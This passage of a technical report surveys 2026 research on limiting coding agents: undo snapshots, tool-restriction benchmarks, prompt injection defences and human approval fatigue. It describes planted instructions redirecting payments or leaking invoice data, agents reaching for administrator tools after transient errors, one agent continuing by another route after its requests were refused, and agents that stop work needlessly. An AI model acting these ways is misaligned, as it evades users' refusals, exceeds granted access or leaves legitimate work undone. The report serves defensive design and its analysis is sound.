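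For files and databases, the adapter can save a snapshot before each change. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that does this before destructive actions. Waghmare and Sufi allow a snapshot to lower an action's class only if the system confirms the snapshot before acting. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshot, or one bad command could destroy both it and the original data.

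Restoring a snapshot can erase later edits. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this happened every time an agent edited a file, somebody else edited it later, and the system then restored the old version. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the system left the file for a person to resolve the conflict.

Even a documented undo command can fail. Waghmare and Sufi had classed a git commit as restorable because git's soft reset command reverses it. That worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge, the reset restored the files and the branch without restoring git's record that a merge was in progress. Committing the same files again would then create an ordinary commit, with no record that the two branches had been joined. The test used only two examples, but one failure is enough to show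 that the R1 label needs a condition.

Snapshots may not save many approvals either. In the replay of recorded runs, they removed one of the 1,904 approval requests in harmless runs and 14 requests in runs that contained an attack, so some changes made during attacks would have gone ahead without anyone seeing them first.

When the original state can't be restored exactly, a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a charge, may be good enough. Database designers have used this approach since the 1980s for long, multi-step operations called sagas. If a later step fails, the system runs a compensating action for each completed step. The adapter needs a record of what each compensating action costs and how long it remains available.

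A stricter system could refuse any action it has no known way to reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom work. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. Stronger models often did worse, and the best retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, but they suggest that refusing every such action would block a lot of legitimate work that a person could allow at an approval step.

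None of these methods can undo a disclosure. If an agent publishes a file from acme/shop, Acme can delete the page within a minute, but somebody may already have copied it. A delay can help only if it comes before publication. Acme can sometimes make the copy useless, for instance by replacing a leaked key, but it can't replace its customers' home addresses. Publishing those would need approval beforehand, however good Acme's backups were.

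## Benchmark experiments on restricting an agent's tools

Acme could skip the adapters, give its agent broad tools and tell it not to misuse them. This would take far less work, but it depends on how reliably models follow such instructions. Several experiments from 2026 compare instructions with limits enforced by software, and others narrow an agent's tools at each step of a task.

### An instruction compared with a filter

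For *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) wrote 200 tasks to tempt models into using tools outside their role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Each task showed the model between 71 and 182 tools, some permitted and some forbidden, and required it to call one.

Uppala tested three models in three conditions. In the first, the model received no guidance. In the second, its instructions listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it and checked each call in case the model guessed a tool's name. The table shows how often the model chose a forbidden tool.

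| Model | No guidance | Instruction | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros result from the proxy's design, so they would be the same for any model. The instruction helped every model, but by very different amounts. Llama, a small model, followed it better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A developer could hardly have predicted these differences without running the test.

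The rates for the instruction may overstate the rates in ordinary use, because the models had to call a tool and could not decline. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models choose whether to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of these requests, compared with 13% for Llama.

Uppala also measured how the proxy affected success on 140 legitimate requests. Compared with the instruction, the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5's, which was below 20% either way. The proxy never refused a permitted call, so the changes must come from how the models responded to a different list of tools.

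The proxy filters tools by their field of work, such as payments or analytics, and doesn't check the arguments. It could hide a merge tool from Acme's agent, but it couldn't restrict a pull request tool to acme/shop.

### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

An agent may also be able to choose between permitted tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated scenarios, each with six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three were ordinary tools, and the other three had wider access or bypassed safeguards. For example, an agent asked to enrol a student in a course could submit the enrolment through the adviser's system or force the entry as an administrator.

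The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a service being briefly unavailable, but a second call would succeed. The stronger tools always worked the first time. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a stronger tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this choice much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

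Something similar could happen at Acme. If the adapter that opens draft pull requests is briefly unavailable and the agent also has a shell with the developer's token, the agent may push the fix to main instead. Adding a narrow tool therefore does little good unless Acme also removes the broad one.

General safety training didn't stop agents from choosing stronger tools too early. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but only reduced that model's rate of choosing stronger tools too early from 68.8% to 62.5%. For a second model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to avoid the administrator's tool when the request is harmless, such as enrolling a student.

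Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalised them for turning to stronger ones too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests changed little. But the training used the same kind of simulation as the test, in which an ordinary tool always works on the second attempt, so the models may partly have learned this rule, which real services don't follow.

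### Instructions and labels

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. They also tested a label in each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The agent could ignore both the instruction and the label.

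| Model | Guidance | Used a stronger tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Instruction and labels | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Instruction | 1.5% | 4.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Instruction and labels | 0.0% | 2.4% | 65.8% |
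| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instruction | 0.7% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instruction and labels | 0.9% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

The original measure overstates how well the guidance worked, because it does not count cases where the agent uses a stronger tool after each ordinary tool has failed once, even though a retry would have worked. With both the instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B almost never used a stronger tool too early, but it still eventually used one in 39.3% of scenarios. Labels without the instruction mostly delayed the use of a stronger tool.

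Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, which is safe, but it often finished none of the user's work. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction helped, probably because it told the model to retry.

These rates also depend on the test setup. Yang and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B chose a stronger tool too early in 55.9% of scenarios, but Parkinson and colleagues found 12.9% on the same scenarios. In the second study, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

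Acme should probably include a sentence about retrying and least privilege, since adding one takes almost no effort. Parkinson and colleagues recommend visible labels as a complement to enforcement because an agent can ignore the labels.

### AgentDojo and its early defences

Most experiments with enforced limits use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection. Its agents work with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office services. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. AgentDojo scores completed tasks separately from successful attacks, so a defence can't get a good result by blocking everything.

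AgentDojo came with a simple tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model picks the tools that the task seems to need, and the software withholds the rest. Instructions planted in that data therefore cannot influence the choice of tools. The filter can withhold the payment tool if the task is to summarise a bill, but not if the task is to pay it, so an instruction hidden in the bill may still change the recipient. According to Betser and colleagues, AgentDojo's built-in defences either reduced successful attacks only modestly or prevented the agent from completing many tasks.

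*Progent* (2025) checks individual tool calls against a policy. For its AgentDojo tests, the researchers wrote general rules, such as always permitting harmless read-only tools. GPT-4o then wrote further rules for each task and updated them as the agent worked. Updating the rules helps when a task turns out to need another tool, but a model that has read an attacker's text might write a bad rule. This is why Mellafe Zuvic wanted no model output in the policy.

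CaMeL, also from 2025, tracks data through a program that the agent writes first. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's policies as rules set in advance that restrict how untrusted data can reach sensitive actions.

In Betser and colleagues' comparison, few attacks succeeded against Progent or CaMeL. Progent completed clearly fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, and CaMeL's completion rate was very low. However, Betser and colleagues were promoting a rival system and took these figures from the Progent and CaMeL papers. Differences in the underlying models could explain part of the gap in task completion.

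### Narrowing the tools at each step

AgenTRIM, Betser and colleagues' own system, divides tools into low-risk and high-risk. By default, a tool is high-risk if it changes something outside the agent. At each step, the agent proposes some tool calls, and the system decides which tools to make available:

- If every proposed tool is low-risk, the agent may use all the low-risk tools.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, it may use only those it proposed.
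- If the proposal mixes the two, it may use only low-risk tools and has to propose the others again later.

A hijacked agent that proposes only a payment would get the payment tool under these rules. The main protection is then a second model, which must approve each high-risk call and receives only a short summary of the task's progress. Another model writes that summary partly from tool outputs, so it might still contain a planted instruction.

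Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM allowed fewer successful attacks than any of AgentDojo's built-in defences and completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. They attribute the good completion rate partly to breaking tasks into short steps, so it isn't clear that having fewer tools made the agent more capable.

In Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, a risky tool stays hidden until certain facts are established. Let F be the set of tools that could usefully come next, S the set of facts established so far, and A(t) the set of facts that tool t requires. The agent then sees:

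visible tools = every t in F such that t is low-risk or A(t) ⊆ S

For instance, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the recipient is confirmed. Only trusted steps may establish such facts, so writing "the recipient is confirmed" in an email has no effect.

Iyer and Babu wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful, with three attacks for each. They first tested a simulated agent that obeyed every attack it could. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. A simpler filter, which showed only tools useful for the next step, reduced the success rate to 25%, and the full system reduced it to zero without causing any task to fail. Tests with seven commercial and open models gave the same rates, 25% with the simpler filter and zero with the full system.

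Such uniform results reflect the tasks more than the models. Iyer and Babu wrote 20 of the 80 tasks so that the simpler filter would expose a dangerous shortcut, which accounts for the 25%. When they let attacks forge the required facts, the full system also failed in 25% of trials. In their email tasks, reading the original message is enough to confirm the recipient. Once a tool is visible, the system doesn't check its arguments, so a hijacked agent could then send its reply to someone else.

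### Deriving the arguments from the task

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, also checks each call's arguments. Before the agent starts work, each service uses a model to translate the user's request into a small program. Ordinary software then uses the program to work out which calls to permit. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of 400 dollars, Chase will accept a payment of 100 dollars to Citi but will reject a payment of 101 dollars or a payment to anybody else. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it.

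Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on an adapted version of AgentDojo with 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or a recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and let the agent complete 71 of the 100 tasks without asking the user anything. The other 29 tasks left out a detail or referred to instructions stored elsewhere. After they were rewritten to be explicit, PAuth let the agent complete all 100.

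When PAuth stops a call, it asks the user for permission, so the protection still depends on the user's answer. The four models that translated the tasks made no mistakes, although three were run on only part of the test. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were favourable because most were unambiguous.

PAuth would work less well for fixing a test in acme/shop. A service could derive the repository and the issue number from the developer's request, but not the patch, which the agent has to write. PAuth treats such a value as unknown and never matches it to anything the agent supplies. Acme would have to leave the patch unchecked at this stage and rely on the reviewer.

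### The cost in capability

Narrow tools may make an agent less capable, because nobody can foresee every operation a task will need. The experiments give some support to this concern. Qwen completed fewer legitimate requests behind Uppala's proxy, and PAuth had to interrupt the user in 29 of 100 tasks in AgentDojo's original wording. But Llama did slightly better with fewer tools, and Iyer and Babu's system completed every task at its recommended setting. At a lower setting, it completed 89%, because it withheld tools that some tasks needed.

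The best-known early evidence on coding favoured specialised tools. SWE-agent (2024) gave models commands built for searching, viewing and editing files, and they fixed more bugs than with an ordinary shell. The later mini-SWE-agent, used with newer models, does well on the same kind of work with only a shell. The special commands seem to have made up for weaknesses that newer models mostly don't have.

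Neither result is evidence about security. SWE-agent's commands made files easier to read and edit, but they did not reduce the agent's authority, because it could also run shell commands. A draft-only tool instead limits which effects can leave the sandbox, and Acme can set that limit without restricting the agent's work inside.

If capable models work well with a shell, keeping the shell in a closed container and using narrow tools only for what leaves it should preserve most of the agent's ability to fix bugs. The agent will still have trouble when a task needs a website that isn't on the allowed list or access to a running service.

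None of these experiments directly measured how much narrower tools hinder an agent. A fair test would give the same model the same bugs twice, once with a shell and a token with broad permissions, and once with a shell in a container and a draft-only tool. It would then compare the bugs fixed, the time taken and the harmful changes that reached GitHub.

### What the benchmarks cannot show

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a policy expresses what the user meant to allow and whether the software follows it. The experiments mostly test whether the software follows the policy, often with limits the researchers set themselves.

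| System | What it limits | Who or what sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Uppala's proxy | The tools an agent can see and call | The researcher, by assigning tools and roles to fields of work |
| *Progent* | Individual tool calls | The researchers for general rules, a model for each task |
| Betser and colleagues' AgenTRIM | The tools available at each step, and each risky call | A general definition of risk, plus a model that judges risky calls |
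| Iyer and Babu's gate | The tools visible at each step | The researchers, by labelling each tool and the facts it requires |
| Sharma and colleagues' PAuth | Each call and its arguments | A model at each service, working from the user's request |

Researchers who write both the tasks and the labels know which tools each task needs, but Acme's developers would have to label their tools before knowing every task. A labeling mistake could expose a dangerous tool or block useful work.

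The attacks are also mostly fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and try something else. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the harmful call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attacker already controlled the model, so the result doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. This tests enforcement better, because a cautious model can't make a weak policy look good. But the test covers only the harmful calls that AgentDojo defines.

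Simulated services leave out many of the problems that real adapters have to handle. They typically have no renamed repositories, commit hooks or deployments that start after a push. A policy can therefore get a perfect score and still fail on GitHub, where a permitted call may have effects that weren't simulated.

The benchmarks rarely test draft-only changes or repository checks directly. None of AgentDojo's four settings involves a code-hosting service. Yang and colleagues do include coding tasks, but one of them treats a tool that submits and merges a configuration change as an ordinary, low-privilege choice. An agent would get full marks on that task for merging the change itself, which a draft-only tool is meant to prevent.

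Acme can fill some of this gap itself using the method from *Bounded Agents*. In a test copy of its repositories, a developer could insert calls that would merge a pull request, push to acme/payments and post private code in acme/docs, then check that each one fails. She should also run a few dozen past issues through the same tools and count the legitimate calls the tools block.

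## Studies and usage data on people who approve agent actions

An approval gate can show exactly what will run and block anything else, but the approver may still approve a deletion they would have rejected after a moment's thought. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people make this kind of mistake. Most of them look at permission prompts, in which an agent asks its user to allow one action, such as running a command. People miss many bad requests, which affects how many gates Acme should build and which decisions it could leave to software.

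### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

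Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, which can judge actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other numbers in this table are calculated from those counts.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
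| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so a person who clicks through prompts adds very little as a second check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request as they answer more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who answered prompts fastest. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

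The experiment may understate how often developers catch dangerous commands. The testers weren't working in their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment. A developer at Acme would probably look harder at a command that threatened her own work. The experiment could also overstate how often developers catch them, because people tend to take more care when they know they're being evaluated, and real dangerous requests are often less obvious than these. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or most people are careful now and then.

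Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The finding that people missed most of the commands is better supported than the size of the classifier's lead.

### Approving out of habit

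Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in a hundred deserved a refusal. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for a piece of work. Although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, they evidently read it. Unlike plans, which concern the developer's own project, permission prompts often concern a line of shell code.

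Many users have also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as "python", which permits nearly as much. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

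*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

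Developers report much the same behaviour. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

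In the same survey, however, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is a reason to reserve prompts for the actions that matter, since people seem willing to examine those.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Acme therefore shouldn't assume that its best code reviewers will also be good at approving branch deletions.

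Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of those aware of an agent security or privacy problem, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible, but a security briefing is still unlikely to fix approval fatigue.

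### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which the classifier judges actions and the user sees few prompts. It is now the starting mode in Claude Code's terminal and VS Code versions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although a setting inside a repository can't turn it on. An action can take one of three routes:

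- Tools that only read or search run immediately, as does anything the user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow any code, such as the ones for "python".
- Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later with git.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

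The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead to a bad decision, or the tools' output, where planted instructions usually arrive. A first pass gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass analyzes the action at more length and makes the final decision.

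When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits how long an over-eager agent can keep trying variations.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
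| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real over-eager ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second pass, the classifier blocks far fewer harmless actions but misses more than twice as many over-eager ones. At the 0.4% rate, a session with 500 harmless actions would have about two blocks, compared with more than 40 from the first pass alone. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine actions out of 52. By a standard calculation, the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%.

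In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, the developer at Acme might ask an agent to "clean up the pull request", and the agent might force-push over a colleague's commits. The classifier may detect the force-push and still treat her request as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An approval gate like the one Acme could build avoids this mistake because each approval covers one stored action, so nobody has to infer consent from an earlier request.

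Changes to the classifier since March have lowered its overall miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

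Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the checks, the test provides little evidence about how well the classifier works.

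### An independent test with ambiguous tasks

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests for routine infrastructure work in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. A similar request at Acme might be "remove the old branches", with no definition of "old". The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers checked each one against what the user had authorised.

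Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that records the system's state. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

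Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. The test also came before the changes that followed Apollo Research's attacks. But vague requests are common in ordinary work, and the classifier's error rate evidently depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed. Acme would have to try the classifier on its own requests to learn what its error rate would be.

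Acme's closed container would deal with the file edits, because an edit made there can leave only as part of a draft pull request.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

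These percentages don't show how often each mode leads to harm, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 500 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. With the reported shares, about six of the flagged manual sessions and 12 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have the lower percentage but twice as many sessions with serious harm. Nothing suggests this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing how many sessions of each kind the system flagged.

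Users also choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. That would make manual approval look worse even if it prevented a lot of harm. A stronger study would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions. Until someone runs one, the comparison gives some support to the tester experiment but can't replace it.

### What the approver sees

A better approval prompt might help people refuse more of the right requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using a problem that ordinary prompts hide. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.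 The request is harmful only because of an earlier step, as when an agent reads a secret and then publishes a comment.

In one study, researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
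|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the statement for report.csv, the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The statement links to the events that support this, and the volunteer decides whether the user's restriction forbids sending the file.

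Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the plainest prompt, and 30.8 points lower with the statement of consequences. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the statement's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement may therefore have been no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, though volunteers decided somewhat faster with it. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the statement.

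Only 20 people used each prompt, and they were unpaid volunteers from social media, not professional reviewers. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, which would make people more cautious than usual. The results support showing more facts, but the exact rates probably won't apply to Acme.

A statement of consequences also has to be right, because a confident but wrong one could mislead an approver who would otherwise have checked. To get it right, software has to record which files the agent read and which it created from them. In a separate test, this software recognised 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked everything it flagged or couldn't judge, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one small model, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When parts of the record were missing, it did much worse at recognising violations that built up over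 several steps. Narrow tools make this record easier to keep.

The practitioner studies suggest showing approvers two more things. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts include whether an action can be undone, because people in their study cared about this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) less often approved destructive commands without close review. These developers may just be more careful in general, but a list of changes does give an approver something to check.

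When an agent asks to delete the "old-discounts" branch, Acme's page could show this at the top: "Deletes 14 commits that exist on no other branch. Anyone can restore them for 30 days." When an agent asks to comment on a public issue, the page could show: "Contains text from acme/payments, which is private. Anyone will be able to read it." Both messages describe what will happen, so an approver can judge them without knowing the command.

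### Rules written in advance

People could decide beforehand what an agent may do, instead of answering each request. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

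One group of participants approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had not already approved. A third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. People who wrote them blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action and 53.9% for those who had the model's help. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between writing rules and deciding on every action was reliable. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

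The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made its request, and then usually said yes. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them, whereas people who decided on every action approved two-fifths. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the study can't show this.

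For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action in the simulation without stopping any useful work, but only ten of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known the outcome in advance, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

The experiment has some weaknesses. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, though the results among the first 94 participants were similar. Nothing real was at stake, and the four categories were very broad. Software developers might write better rules, but in the usage data from Claude Code, their rules tend to be too permissive.

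A rule adds protection only if nobody has to decide case by case. Acme can enforce its strictest rules by leaving out tools. For example, if no tool reads acme/payments, nobody has to refuse a late-afternoon request to read it. It also seems better for the company to make these choices than to leave them to each developer. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom agents had, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. If Acme's developers are like those surveyed, leaving the choices to them would make an agent's limits depend more on who started the task than on what the task was.

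Some systems infer rules from a user's past answers to approval requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests that the system instead detect a pattern, such as frequent messages to one recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. This is safer than learning rules without asking, though a tired user may approve the proposed rule as readily as any other request.

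### Few gates, with a classifier for some of the rest

People refused very different shares of bad requests in the three experiments.

| Who decided | Bad requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One, in a session that could exceed 50 prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | Seven out of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with the plainest prompt | Six out of 12 | 45.0% |

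The frequency of bad requests can't fully explain the differences in refusal rates, since the volunteers saw bad requests most often but refused a smaller share of them than Yan's participants did. The experiments also used different people and different definitions of a bad request. But Anthropic's figure, by far the lowest, comes from the only experiment in which bad requests were rare, as one would expect if people stop looking for something they seldom see. Nearly every request at a real approval step will also be legitimate, so Anthropic's figure is the better guide to real use, which is worrying.

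Careful review also takes time. At 33 seconds per decision, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, while five would take less than three minutes. Approvers who are too suspicious also refuse good requests. If ten of 1,000 requests were bad and approvers behaved like the volunteers who saw a statement of consequences, they would stop about eight bad requests and refuse about 140 good ones. Developers wouldn't tolerate that for long, and approvers would soon start approving more requests.

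These findings support using very few approval gates. Acme can first remove tools the agent doesn't need and make other actions reversible, for instance by archiving branches before deleting them. Developers seem to want this too. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on the agent, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. The remaining gates should cover irreversible actions, such as releasing customer data.

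Fewer requests won't be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. The approver also needs the relevant facts and should be someone who isn't in the middle of the task. Acme could run a similar experiment by occasionally sending its approvers a dangerous request that the executing step will ignore. This would show whether the approval step works, and approvers who expect such tests might look more closely.

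Refusing a request must also keep the agent from doing the same thing another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. He couldn't tell whether that method respected his refusals. If Acme's agent can delete branches only through one narrow tool, refusing the request prevents the deletion.

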